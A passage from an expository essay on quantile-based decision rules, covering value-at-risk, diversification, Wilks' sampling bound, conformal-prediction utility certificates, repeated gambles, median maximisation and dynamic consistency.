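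How serious this is depends on what rationality requires. Some theorists, as Manski describes them, find the axioms of expected utility so compelling that they regard any departure as irrational. Others think the theory is basically right but needs modifying. A few would accept any consistent ranking of probability distributions as rational. Manski takes the last view and adds only the requirement of weak dominance. On this view, the agent in the example has made no mistake, because the agent wanted a payout with 60% confidence, and a 70% chance of 100 provides that while a 56% chance does not.

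Some economists also consider independence too strong for other reasons. Bassett and colleagues recount that Schmeidler thought it "may be too powerful to be acceptable" and proposed to apply it only to options that are comonotonic, meaning that their payoffs never move in opposite directions. For payoffs of this kind, secured payouts simply add up:

S_α(X + Z) = S_α(X) + S_α(Z)

Suppose, for example, a firm compares two products whose profits both rise with demand. A subsidy that also rises with demand adds the same amount to both secured payouts, so it cannot change the firm's choice. However, satisfying this weaker condition does not remove the reversal in the earlier example, where the agent combines options by chance instead of adding their payoffs. Anyone who finds independence convincing for such gambles will still object to the rule. In Allais's problem, many people's choices violate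 independence, although the confidence rule does not reproduce those choices.

### When one option is plainly better

The confidence rule never ranks a dominated option above the option that dominates it, but it can rank them equally. Suppose C lost its top prize, so that it paid 30 with probability 0.95 and nothing otherwise. The original C pays the same except in one case out of ten, when it pays 1,000 instead of 30. At α = 0.9, both versions secure 30, so the agent is indifferent between them and would not pay anything for a 10% chance of an extra 970.

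Manski calls this a "disagreeable feature" of the rule and says the rule treats too many options as equally good. The proposed repair is a sequence of confidence levels. The agent compares the options at the first level and moves to the next only if they tie.

| Confidence level | C | C without its top prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 30 |

An agent who uses these three levels in order chooses C at the third step. If the third level were 0.2, the options would still be tied, so a short list of levels doesn't always break ties. Manski and Mullahy cite a 1978 result by Levy and Kroll that one option strictly dominates another if and only if its quantiles are never lower and at least one is higher. The agent will therefore always prefer the dominant option if the sequence of levels distinguishes any two distributions, as one that includes every fraction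 between 0 and 1 does. The repaired rule is still ordinal, unlike Easwaran's maximedian rule, under which the agent breaks ties with a weighted sum of payoffs.

The repair fixes the problem with dominance but otherwise changes little, because the later levels matter only in an exact tie. At α = 0.9, a sure 30.01 still beats C, however large C's top prize is. When payoffs vary continuously, exact ties are rare, and the agent almost always decides at the first level.

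Rostek also suggests extending the model to more than one quantile, such as a worst, a typical and a best case. If the agent weighed these against each other instead of taking them in order, a large gain at one level could make up for a small loss at another. But the agent would be comparing the sizes of gains and losses, so the rule would no longer be ordinal.

### Losses below the secured payout

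The rule gives no weight to rare losses, so an agent may accept a risk of them for a very small payment. Suppose a firm with α = 0.95 can sell disaster cover for a premium of 1, and there is a 4% chance of a disaster that would cost it 1 million. With 95% confidence, the firm gets at least 0 if it sells nothing and at least 1 if it sells the cover. It therefore sells, even though it loses 39,999 on average. It would still sell if the premium were 0.01 or the disaster cost 1 billion.

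Ordinality is only a partial defence of the rule. An agent who only ranks outcomes can't measure the size of a loss, which explains why the agent ignores it. But ordinality doesn't explain why the agent ignores the 4% chance of ruin, since ruin is also the lowest-ranked outcome.

*An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021) shows how closely this fault is tied to the rule. The paper covers a wider family of rules, in which the permitted chance of falling short can depend on the payout. It shows that, under mild assumptions, a property called locality defines the family. Locality means that changes entirely above or entirely below an option's value do not affect that value.

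The wider family offers some protection. A firm could accept a 5% chance of falling short in ordinary cases but only a 1% chance of losing 1,000 or more. The 4% chance of disaster would exceed the 1% limit, so the firm would not sell the cover. It would still ignore a disaster with a 0.5% chance of happening.

Other rules that limit the probability of disaster have the same weakness. Bassett and colleagues note that Roy's safety-first rule does not account for "the magnitude of the disasters lurking within the permitted probability of ruin". Armstrong (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, shows that adding a limit on expected shortfall can also be ineffective, and that limits on value-at-risk are weaker still. Reasonable limits on expected utility, by contrast, are effective in any market that offers no riskless profit. But to set one, a firm or regulator has to choose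 a cardinal utility function, a choice the confidence rule was meant to avoid.

### Diversification

Suppose two independent bonds each pay 100 with probability 0.96 and nothing otherwise. An investor can put all the money in one bond or half in each. The expected value is 96 either way.

| Payoff | One bond | Half in each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.9216 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.0768 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.0016 |
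| Secured payout at α = 0.95 | 100 | 50 |
| Expected shortfall over the worst 5% | 20 | 48.4 |

Splitting the money cuts the chance of losing everything from 4% to 0.16%, but an investor with α = 0.95 prefers the single bond. Expected shortfall ranks the split higher. The worst 5% of cases for the single bond are the 4% in which it pays nothing and another 1% in which it pays 100, for an average of 20. For the split, they are the 0.16% in which both bonds fail and another 4.84% in which the investor receives 50, for an average of 48.4.

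Even when the money can be spread equally over 100 such bonds, the investor still prefers the single bond. There is a 95% chance that no more than seven of the 100 fail, so the portfolio secures 93, while the single bond secures 100.

This example illustrates the best-known objection to value-at-risk. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a measure of risk should have. A holding that never pays less than another should not count as riskier. Adding a sure amount of money should reduce the risk by that amount, and doubling a holding should double its risk. The fourth, subadditivity, is that the risk of two holdings together should be no greater than the sum of their separate risks. Value-at-risk has the first three properties but not subadditivity.

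A bank could therefore reduce its measured risk by splitting itself up. Suppose it makes two independent loans of 100, each with a 4% chance of total loss. At 95% confidence, each loan has a value-at-risk of 0. The chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, so the two together have a value-at-risk of 100. If regulators required capital equal to value-at-risk, the bank would need 100 to hold both loans, but two subsidiaries holding one loan each would need none. International banking rules have moved towards expected shortfall, although Fadina and colleagues note that value-at-risk is still widely used.

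Subadditivity can be disputed, because a merger can create new risks. If two companies are separate, one can fail without bringing down the other, but if they merge, a large loss in one part can ruin the whole.

The confidence rule discourages diversification only in some cases. For the two bonds, it favours the single bond only when α is above 0.9216 and at most 0.96. Above 0.96, the single bond secures nothing, while the split secures 50 for any α up to 0.9984. If payoffs are jointly normal and α is at least 0.5, two holdings combined always secure at least the sum of what they secure separately. This is because the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations.

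De Castro and colleagues prove that if two risky assets have the same worst case, an investor with a high enough α always holds some of each, while one with a low enough α holds only the riskier asset. For example, if two independent assets each pay an amount that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, then at α = 0.9 the investor compares the payouts reached with 90% probability, which are 10 for one asset and 22.4 for an even split. At α = 0.1, the payouts reached with 10% probability are 90 for one asset and 77.6 for the split. They point out that many real investors diversify less than standard theory recommends, and they offer the quantile rule as a complement to expected utility, not as a method for every problem.

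Ordinality and diversification conflict at a deeper level. Bassett and colleagues cite a theorem about measures of risk that depend only on the payoff distribution and add up for comonotonic holdings. Such a measure has all four properties above exactly when it is a mixture of expected shortfalls. But by Chambers's theorem, an ordinal rule that respects dominance must be a quantile. Maximin is the only rule that meets both sets of conditions.

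To see why every α between 0 and 1 fails, suppose two different events each have probability α, and two assets each pay 100 if their own event happens. Each asset secures 100. Together they pay 200 only if both events happen, which has a probability below α, so they secure at most 100. An agent who wants an ordinal rule that never penalises diversification can therefore use probabilities only to tell which outcomes are possible.

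Rostek replies that the coherence critique of value-at-risk rests on the concerns of people who maximise an average. Banks and investors typically use value-at-risk as a limit while they pursue the highest expected return, and for that purpose it is a poor measure of risk. Someone who maximises a quantile cares about downside risk instead. In the bond example, the chance of receiving less than 100 is 4% with one bond and 7.84% with the split. An investor who owes 100 tomorrow and will go bankrupt if they pay any less is right to choose the single bond. However, Rostek accepts that the rule does not capture a preference for diversification, and warns against using it in decisions where the spread of outcomes matters. The spread matters, for example, to an investor who plans to live on the money and for whom 50 is much better than nothing.

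## When the probabilities must be estimated

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the probability of every payoff. Usually the agent has to estimate these probabilities from past results, experiments or simulations, as players do in games whose payoff distributions are only partly known. The estimates may be wrong, so the agent is uncertain about the probabilities as well as about which payoff it will receive.

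### Two meanings of "95% confident"

Suppose a retail chain is 95% confident that a new shop will earn at least 20,000 a year. If the chain knows from long experience how earnings vary, it may mean that 95% of such shops earn at least that much. If it has records from only a few shops, it may mean that its method of estimating a minimum is correct 95% of the time. The uncertainty comes from variation between shops in the first case and from the chain's ignorance of that variation in the second.

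Mendizábal Sanz (2024) calls these two kinds of uncertainty aleatory and epistemic in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a book from Spain's nuclear regulator. More data reduces only the epistemic kind. With records from 10,000 shops, the chain would know almost exactly the payout that 95% of shops reach, but it still wouldn't know what the next shop will earn.

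Nuclear engineers have to deal with both kinds of uncertainty. In *Thermal and Hydraulic Design* (2007), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks for "95-percent probability at the 95-percent confidence level" that the hottest fuel rod in a reactor will not lose its cooling because a film of steam has formed around it. The first figure is about how conditions in the reactor vary, and the second is about the data behind the estimate. According to Mendizábal Sanz, a 1989 rule on loss-of-coolant accidents required only a "high level of probability", and the accompanying guide set that level at 95% but barely mentioned the second kind of uncertainty.

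The first of the two figures is the confidence level α. The second is the sampling confidence γ, which is the probability, across all the samples the agent might have drawn, that the estimated payout is no higher than the true secured payout.

### A safe payout from 59 observations

With enough independent draws from an option's payoff distribution, the agent can use the lowest draw as a safe estimate of the secured payout, whatever the shape of the distribution. If α is 0.95 and the distribution is continuous, the true secured payout is the 5% quantile, q.

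Each draw exceeds q with probability 0.95, so all n draws exceed it with probability 0.95ⁿ. In that case even the lowest draw is too high to be a safe estimate. Otherwise the lowest draw is at or below q, so the option pays at least that much with probability 0.95 or more. The sampling confidence is therefore

γ = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The confidence is 0.949 with 58 draws and 0.952 with 59. So, with 95% confidence, the option reaches the lowest payout among 59 draws at least 95% of the time. If the distribution has ties, the confidence is at least as high.

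The statistician Samuel Wilks published the general method in 1941 for factory quality control. Since the late 1980s, nuclear engineers have used it to analyse computer simulations of reactor accidents, and 59 is a familiar number in the field.

For other levels, the agent needs αⁿ to be at most 1 − γ, so n must be at least ln(1 − γ) / ln α.

| Confidence level (α) | Draws needed for γ = 0.95 | Draws needed for γ = 0.99 |
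|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 requires about 50% more draws, while raising α from 0.95 to 0.99 requires five times as many. For high α and γ = 0.95, the number of draws needed is roughly 3 / (1 − α).

The lowest draw is a cautious estimate of the secured payout. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested the 59-draw bound on a standard normal distribution. The bound was 2.313 standard deviations from the mean, while the true value is 1.645. For the narrow option used earlier, with mean 8 and standard deviation 2, the estimate would be about 3.4, while the true secured payout is 4.7.

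More draws make the estimate less cautious, because the agent no longer has to use the lowest draw. At the same α and γ, it can safely use the second-lowest of 93 draws or the third-lowest of 124.

With only 59 draws, the third-lowest is above the true secured payout in 43% of samples, so γ is only 0.57. An agent might still use it because 57 of the 59 draws, or about 97%, are at least that high, while only 56, or just under 95%, are higher. Averaged over all possible samples, a new draw reaches this payout with probability exactly 57/60, or 0.95.

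The agent also has to allow for the number of options. If it estimates safe payouts for ten options from separate samples of 59, there is a 39% chance that at least one estimate is too high. Choosing the option with the highest estimate makes the agent more likely to pick an overestimated one. To be 95% confident in all ten estimates at once, the agent can set γ to 0.995 for each, which takes 104 draws per option.

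### Why the far tail is hard to learn

If a disaster has a 1% chance of occurring on each draw, there is a 55% chance that a sample of 59 independent draws will not include it. If the disaster has a 0.1% chance, that figure rises to 94%. An agent who wants to use a high α to guard against rare losses needs a sample large enough to contain some. This adds to the objection that the rule gives no weight to losses below the secured payout, because the agent may also not know how likely those losses are.

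Assuming a shape for the distribution reduces the number of draws needed but makes the answer depend on the assumption. For example, a normal distribution and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, can both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Confidence level (α) | Secured payout, normal | Secured payout, Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −1.64 | −1.63 |
| 0.99 | −2.33 | −2.77 |
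| 0.999 | −3.09 | −4.39 |

At α = 0.95, the distribution shape the agent assumes hardly affects the payout. At 0.999, the payouts under the two shapes differ by 1.3 standard deviations, and a small sample will probably contain no draws far enough out to check the assumption.

The 59-draw bound holds for a distribution of any shape, provided the draws are independent and come from the same distribution as the future payoff. Fifty-nine monthly returns from a calm market are therefore poor evidence about a crash.

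### Judging a plan for using data

Besides estimating payouts, an agent can compare statistical decision rules, which are plans made in advance that assign an action to every possible sample of data. Wald, who developed maximin, judged a rule by its average performance across all possible samples. In *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, Manski and Tetenov also consider judging a rule by a quantile, here the performance that it reaches in at least a share α of samples.

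Their main example is a health planner who must give everyone one of two treatments. Suppose the old treatment is known to produce an average welfare of 50 per patient. The new one produces either 20 or 80, and the planner has no probabilities for either. A trial will point to the wrong treatment 5% of the time, whichever is better.

| Plan | Mean if new gives 20 | Mean if new gives 80 | Secured at α = 0.9 if new gives 20 | Secured at α = 0.9 if new gives 80 |
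|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the old treatment | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always use the new treatment | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Follow the trial | 48.5 | 78.5 | 50 | 80 |

A planner who applies maximin to the means always uses the old treatment, because its worst mean is 50 and the worst mean from following the trial is 48.5. The planner would ignore the trial even if it were wrong only one time in a million. Leonard Savage mentioned this problem in 1951, and Manski and Tetenov note that researchers have dismissed maximin on mean performance because of it.

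If the planner instead applies maximin to the secured welfare, following the trial ties with always using the old treatment, since both have a minimum of 50. Following the trial is the natural choice between them because it secures 30 more if the new treatment is better.

The planner strictly prefers following the trial only if the old treatment's welfare is uncertain too. Suppose the old treatment gives 50 if the new one gives 80, and 52 if the new one gives 10. The worst mean from following the trial is 49.9, just below the 50 from always using the old treatment, but the worst secured welfare is 52. With an error rate below about 4.8%, the worst mean would also be above 50. So in this case the two criteria differ only in how low the error rate must be for following the trial to be better.

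The quantile in this example is taken over possible trials, not over patients. A planner can care about the average patient and still want protection against a misleading sample.

The criterion is crude, however. At α = 0.9, a trial that is wrong 9% of the time counts as no worse than one that is never wrong, and a trial that is wrong 11% of the time counts as no better than one that is always wrong. Manski and Tetenov apply the criterion to regret, the shortfall from what the planner could have achieved by knowing the truth. If α is below 0.5, the planner can toss a coin and have no regret by this measure, since the coin picks the better treatment half the time. If α is above 0.5 and the new treatment's welfare could lie anywhere in a range around the old one's, then under mild conditions no plan brings the regret to zero in every case, because the trial cannot reliably show which treatment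 is better when the two are almost equally good.

They also point out that timing can matter when the planner does have probabilities for how good the treatments are. A planner who maximises a mean gets the same result by making a plan in advance as by waiting for the data and then choosing the best action. With quantiles, the two approaches generally lead to different choices.

### Utility certificates

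Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, apply the confidence rule to decisions that rely on a predictive model. A doctor, for example, has a chest X-ray, x, and must choose an action before learning the patient's true condition, y. The utility of the action, u, depends on the condition. In their experiment they use these utilities:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More testing |
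|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The doctor needs a policy π, which assigns an action to each X-ray, and a utility certificate ν, which gives a minimum utility for each X-ray. The problem is to

maximise E[ν(X)]

subject to P(u(π(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ α

The doctor wants the highest average certificate, as long as the utility reaches the certificate in at least a share α of cases. (Kiyani and colleagues write α for the allowed failure rate, which is 1 − α here.) A certificate cannot exceed the highest possible utility. Without this limit, the doctor could raise the average indefinitely by attaching huge certificates to the few cases allowed to fail.

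A doctor can solve the problem with prediction sets. Each set lists possible conditions for one X-ray, and the sets must include the true condition in at least a share α of cases. The doctor takes the action whose worst utility among the listed conditions is highest. That worst utility is the certificate, and the doctor gets at least that much whenever the list includes the true condition.

Suppose the probabilities for one patient are 0.86 for normal, 0.10 for COVID-19, 0.03 for pneumonia and 0.01 for lung opacity. The expected utility is 8.61 for no action and 4.55 for more testing, so a doctor who maximises expected utility takes no action. If a list of conditions must include the true one with probability 0.95, it must contain both normal and COVID-19. The worst utility over these two is 0 for no action and 4 for more testing, so a doctor who chooses by the worst utility on the list orders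 more testing, with a certificate of 4. If the required probability is only 0.8, the list can contain normal alone, and the same doctor takes no action, with a certificate of 10.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that working with lists doesn't lower the payout the doctor can secure. Given any policy and certificate, the doctor can list the conditions under which the policy's utility reaches the certificate. The list includes the true condition exactly when the certificate holds. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) likewise shows that, for a single decision, the highest secured payout equals the best worst case over a set with probability at least α. Discarding the worst payoffs, as in the earlier calculations, therefore amounts to applying maximin to a well-chosen prediction set.

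If the doctor has the list of conditions but not their probabilities, maximin over the list is still the best policy in the worst case, provided the allowed failure rate is below one half. This is because the true condition could be the one on the list that is worst for the chosen action.

To find the best lists, the doctor in effect gives each patient a separate confidence level, t(x), and these levels must average at least α. A higher level for one patient lowers that patient's certificate but allows a lower level for someone else. Kiyani and colleagues show that the best levels can be found using a single number, β, which weights confidence against utility. For each patient, the doctor picks the t that maximises the secured utility at level t plus βt, with β chosen so that the levels average α.

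### From a model to a guarantee

The doctor does not know the true probabilities and must use the model's estimates. Because these may be wrong, Kiyani and colleagues correct for errors with a calibration sample, a set of cases with known conditions that the model was not trained on. Their method, Risk-Averse Calibration, adjusts β until the lists include the true condition often enough in this sample, with an allowance for the new case.

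For a new case, the utility reaches the certificate with probability at least α however poor the model is, though a poor model leads to lower certificates. This guarantee requires only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the cases is equally likely. That may not hold if the new patients come from a different hospital.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on a public set of chest X-rays, using 70% of the images for training, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing. They compared it with maximising expected utility on a calibrated model and with three other ways of building prediction sets.

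Maximising expected utility gave the highest average utility, but it led to no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. With an allowed failure rate of 2%, Risk-Averse Calibration reduced this share to below 10% while lowering average utility by less than 5%. It also gave higher certificates than the other prediction-set methods at every failure rate tested.

In a second test, the method decided whether to recommend films to users of the MovieLens site. Recommending a film was worth the user's rating (1 to 5) minus 3, and not recommending it was worth 0. With an allowed failure rate of 5%, the method recommended 75% fewer films rated 1 or 2 than maximising expected utility did, and its average utility was 15% lower.

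These results depend on the utilities. In the X-ray test, leaving COVID-19 untreated scores 0, only 2 below giving antibiotics to a healthy person. If it scored −50, a doctor maximising expected utility would also order tests for the patient in the example, since the expected utility of no action would fall to 3.61. So the method avoids bad mistakes in the X-ray test under these utilities, but a doctor could also avoid many of them by giving serious mistakes a lower score.

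The method also requires cardinal utility, because it averages certificates over patients. It therefore loses an advantage of the confidence rule, which needs only a ranking of outcomes to choose an action from a list. Kiyani and colleagues suggest that future work develop methods that need only preferences.

### A guarantee averaged over cases

The guarantee holds on average over all patients, but the failures can be concentrated in one group. Suppose α is 0.95, half of the patients are certain to be healthy, and each patient in the other half has a 10% chance of having COVID-19 and is otherwise healthy. The doctor cannot tell which patients in the second group are ill.

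| Approach | Action for second group | Certificate for second group | Average certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% guarantee for each patient | More testing | 4 | 7 |
| 95% guarantee on average | No action | 10 | 10 |

Under the averaged guarantee, the best policy is to take no action for anyone. The certificate of 10 holds for everyone in the first group and 90% of the second, which averages 95%. But it fails for every patient who has COVID-19, because each gets a utility of 0.

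With a finite sample and no further assumptions, nobody can guarantee a useful result for each possible X-ray separately, so Kiyani and colleagues use the average. Their theory extends to groups chosen in advance. Requiring 95% in each of the two groups above would lead the doctor to test everyone in the second. They leave guarantees for each true condition or each action to later work. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) examines ways to measure how far a method falls short of a guarantee for each case.

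The guarantee is also an average over calibration samples. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the share of new cases covered by standard prediction sets varies between calibration samples, following a Beta distribution if there are no ties. With 59 calibration cases and α = 0.95, this share averages 0.95 but falls below it in 43% of samples, for the same reason that the third-lowest of 59 draws is often too high. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the lower tail of this distribution to measure how often an agent gets a bad calibration sample. An agent who wants 95% coverage with 95% sampling confidence therefore needs a stricter setting or more data.

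The X-ray problem is simpler than many decisions because the doctor's action doesn't change the condition the patient already has. But a treatment affects the outcome, and past records include only the outcome of the treatment each patient received. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends utility certificates to such cases by letting the outcome depend on the action.

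## Repeated gambles and decisions in stages

Suppose a bet costs 0.30 and pays 1 with probability 0.4, so the agent gains 0.70 or loses 0.30. The average gain is 0.10. At α = 0.5 the bet secures −0.30, because a loss is more likely than a win, so the agent refuses it.

The agent rejects one bet of this kind but accepts two independent ones when it can take them together. The chance of winning at least one is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so the pair secures 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

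The agent therefore has to decide whether one choice covers a single bet, a day's bets or a lifetime's. Someone who maximises expected value can skip this question, because the expected value of several gambles is the sum of their expected values. The secured payouts of independent gambles do not add up this way.

### A hundred bets

A hundred of these bets have a mean gain of 10. Each has a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.49. The variances of independent bets add up, so the standard deviation of the total is 0.49 × √100 ≈ 4.9. The total is close to normally distributed, and the formula for normal payoffs gives

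S₀.₉₅ ≈ 10 − 1.645 × 4.9 ≈ 1.9

S₀.₉₉ ≈ 10 − 2.326 × 4.9 ≈ −1.4

The agent accepts the hundred bets at α = 0.95 and refuses them at α = 0.99. (The exact figures, from the probabilities of each number of wins, are 2 and −1.)

In general, n independent bets with mean μ and standard deviation σ have a total with mean nμ and standard deviation σ√n. Dividing the secured total by n gives

secured payout per bet ≈ μ − z_α σ/√n

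| Number of bets | Per bet at α = 0.95 | Per bet at α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.061 | −0.128 |
| 100 | 0.019 | −0.014 |
| 400 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.092 | 0.089 |

The agent accepts once n is greater than (z_α σ/μ)², which is about 65 bets at α = 0.95, 130 at 0.99 and 230 at 0.999. Adding bets to a small package can make it less attractive. At α = 0.95, the secured total given by the formula falls to about −1.6 at 16 bets before it starts to rise.

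As n grows, the secured payout per bet approaches μ for every α strictly between 0 and 1. Agents with very different confidence levels will therefore all accept a long enough run of similar independent bets with a positive mean. Repeating the gamble brings the confidence rule closer to expected value without the agent having to lower α.

### When repetition does not help

The formula assumes that the bets are independent. If all hundred depend on the same event, the agent gains 70 with probability 0.4 and loses 30 otherwise, which is the original bet on a larger scale. If instead every pair of bets has correlation r, the variance of the average is σ²(r + (1 − r)/n), which never falls below σ²r. Even with r = 0.02, the agent at α = 0.95 refuses the bets however many there are, provided the average is still roughly normal.

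The formula can also fail when payouts have heavy tails. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The average of a hundred independent Cauchy draws has the same distribution as one draw, so repeating the bet never improves the secured payout per bet. If a distribution has a mean but an infinite variance, the average still approaches the mean, but more slowly than the formula implies.

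Finally, the formula can be far off when one gamble outweighs all the others. Suppose an agent with α = 0.95 already holds the hundred bets and can also sell the disaster cover from the earlier example, for a premium of 1 and a 4% chance of losing 1 million. The formula puts the secured total at about −362,000, but the true figure is 0. The probability of no disaster is 0.96, so to secure a total with probability 0.95, the hundred bets must reach their share of it with probability 0.95/0.96 ≈ 0.99. At that level they secure −1, and the premium brings the total to 0.

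The agent secures 2 without the cover, so it turns the cover down, although the firm that judged the same cover in isolation sold it. A premium of 4 would be enough for the agent to accept.

### Rare gains and rare losses

An agent who starts from a sure payoff treats gains and losses very differently. At α = 0.95, starting from a sure 0:

| Gamble | Secured payout |
|---|---|
| Gain 1 million with probability 0.94 | 0 |
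| Gain 1 with probability 0.95 | 1 |
| Lose 1 million with probability 0.05 | 0 |
| Lose 1 with probability 0.06 | −1 |

The agent ignores any gain with a probability below 0.95 and any loss with a probability of up to 0.05. Raising α makes the agent ignore more gains and fewer losses.

Judging gambles together changes both results. Two independent 94% chances of winning a million give a 0.9964 probability of at least one win, so the agent would pay a great deal for the pair. Two independent 5% chances of losing a million give a 0.0975 probability of at least one loss, so the agent would refuse to take on both for two pennies, although it would accept both at a penny each if it considered each risk separately.

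### The median against the mean

In *Median utility rather than mean?*, a 2015 post on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong argued for α = 0.5 based on such combined choices. (This is not the Armstrong cited earlier on expected shortfall.) Armstrong's agent lists every policy it could follow, works out the median result of each over all the decisions it expects to face, and picks the policy with the best median. The mean and median of a distribution differ by at most its standard deviation. As choices accumulate, the standard deviation tends to shrink relative to the mean, so the agent should end up acting much like someone who maximises expected utility.

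The two agents still differ when a chance is tiny and the stakes are enormous. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a small sum, say 5, and promises a vast reward, say a quadrillion. If the promise has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kept, the expected reward is 1,000, so an agent who maximises expected value pays. An agent who maximises the median keeps the 5. Armstrong accepts that this agent would pay if it faced enough independent muggings, about 690 billion in this example, because at least one promise would then probably be kept. Armstrong also considers it an advantage of the median that it exists for the Cauchy distribution and the St Petersburg gamble.

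Armstrong points out that the same indifference to small chances leads to bad decisions about seat belts. If a driver has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident on each trip and makes 50,000 trips, the lifetime risk is about 5%. A seat belt that removed this risk would not change the median outcome, so the driver would not make even the small effort to buckle it.

Armstrong answers that nobody faces this choice in isolation. People also decide whether to look before crossing the road, whether to smoke and how close to stand to a cliff edge. If the combined risk of death without precautions is well above 50%, the agent has to take precautions until the risk falls below 50%. That would still leave a risk of death of almost 50%. However, injuries are more common than deaths, and Armstrong argues that an agent who wants to keep the chance of any injury below 50% will also make death much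 less likely.

Several commenters were not persuaded. One replied that the agent has no reason to prefer a 49% chance of a light injury to a 49% chance of death if the other 51% of outcomes are the same. Precautions against injury reduce the risk of death only if they prevent both. The same commenter gave house insurance as an everyday decision that the agent gets wrong. Losing a house puts the owner in the worse half of outcomes with or without a payout, so insurance seems worth nothing to the agent.

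Armstrong replied by adding more decisions, including all the owner's other financial choices. This helps a little, because the added uncertainty lets the rare loss affect the median, but the size of the loss still makes no difference. Suppose a house worth 300,000 has a 1% chance of burning down, and the owner's other wealth is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50,000. The risk of fire then lowers the owner's median wealth by about 630, so the owner would pay up to about 630 for full cover, although the average loss is 3,000. If the house were worth 3 million, the average loss would be 30,000, but the owner would still pay only about 630.

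Armstrong conceded that median maximisers choose badly in isolated problems but maintained that their decisions improve as the problems are combined. The commenter answered that improvement is not enough if the decisions remain bad, and that a method that fails on easy problems cannot be trusted on hard ones. An agent that looks only at the median sees no difference between an isolated choice about wearing a seat belt and an isolated mugging, because both involve a small sacrifice now and a small chance of something very important. The agent refuses both, so it does not refuse the mugger for a good reason.

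The commenter also asked why anyone should approximate the mean instead of maximising it. An expected-utility agent whose utility has an upper limit can also refuse the mugger. Armstrong was willing to accept such a limit but thought that imposing one just to avoid muggers was no more principled than using the median. He also still wanted a method that works when there is no mean.

As a compromise, another commenter proposed imagining n draws from the option and using the median of their average. With n = 1 this is the ordinary median, and as n grows it approaches the mean, if there is one, though not always smoothly. For option C, which has a 10% chance of 1,000 and a mean of 125.5, the result is 30 with six draws and about 164 with seven, because seven draws are more likely than not to include a 1,000. The commenter later preferred Armstrong's follow-up, the "mean of quantiles". No one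 in the discussion had an objective way to choose n, and someone who picks a large n to make insurance worthwhile also becomes more vulnerable to muggers.

### A gamble in two stages

So far the agent has made every choice in advance. New problems arise if the agent learns something and then chooses again.

Suppose α is 0.6 and the agent has a 0.7 chance of reaching a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.7. Otherwise the agent gets nothing. An agent who works backwards finds that the gamble has a secured payout of 100, since 0.7 is above 0.6. The first stage is then a 0.7 chance of something worth 100, so its secured payout is also 100. But the overall chance of receiving 100 is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is below 0.6, so the secured payout of the whole is 0.

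This can make the agent abandon its own plan. Suppose an agent that reaches the gamble can swap it for a sure 40. At the start, the agent plans to swap, because that secures 40 (it has a 0.7 chance of reaching the gamble), whereas planning to gamble secures 0. But once the agent arrives, the gamble secures 100 and the swap only 40, so it wants to gamble. This is the same violation of independence as before, but spread over time.

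Working backwards can also make an option look worse than it is. Suppose an agent has two independent chances to win 100, each with probability 0.5, and the second comes only if the first fails. Each chance secures 0 at α = 0.6, so an agent who works backwards values the two together at 0. But the overall probability of winning 100 is 0.75, which exceeds 0.6, so the two chances together secure 100.

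### Valuing one stage at a time

One response is to make the backward calculation the definition of what the agent wants. de Castro and Galvao (2018), in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, which appeared in final form in 2019, call these recursive quantile preferences. The value of a plan at time t is

V_t = u(c_t) + β S_α(V_{t+1})

Here c_t is the agent's current consumption, u is its utility function, and β, between 0 and 1, discounts the future. The agent applies the confidence rule to next period's value, which includes the secured value of the period after that, and so on.

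de Castro and Galvao prove that these preferences are dynamically consistent. If two plans are the same today, and one is at least as good as the other whatever happens tomorrow, then it is at least as good today. The quantile of the total does not have this property. For example, let α be 0.6, and let a fair coin determine what options X and Y pay.

| | Heads | Tails | Secured before the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
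| X | 101 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 10 for certain | 10 |
| Y | 100 for certain | 100 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0 | 100 |

Before the flip, an agent who looks at the total prefers Y, which pays 100 with probability 0.75. After the flip, the agent prefers X either way, because X secures 101 to Y's 100 after heads and 10 to Y's 0 after tails. A trader could charge this agent to swap X for Y before the flip and charge again to swap back afterwards, leaving the agent with X and less money.

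An agent with recursive preferences values X at 10 and Y at 0 before the flip. It keeps X throughout, so the trader makes nothing, but it also passes up Y, which pays 100 three times in four.

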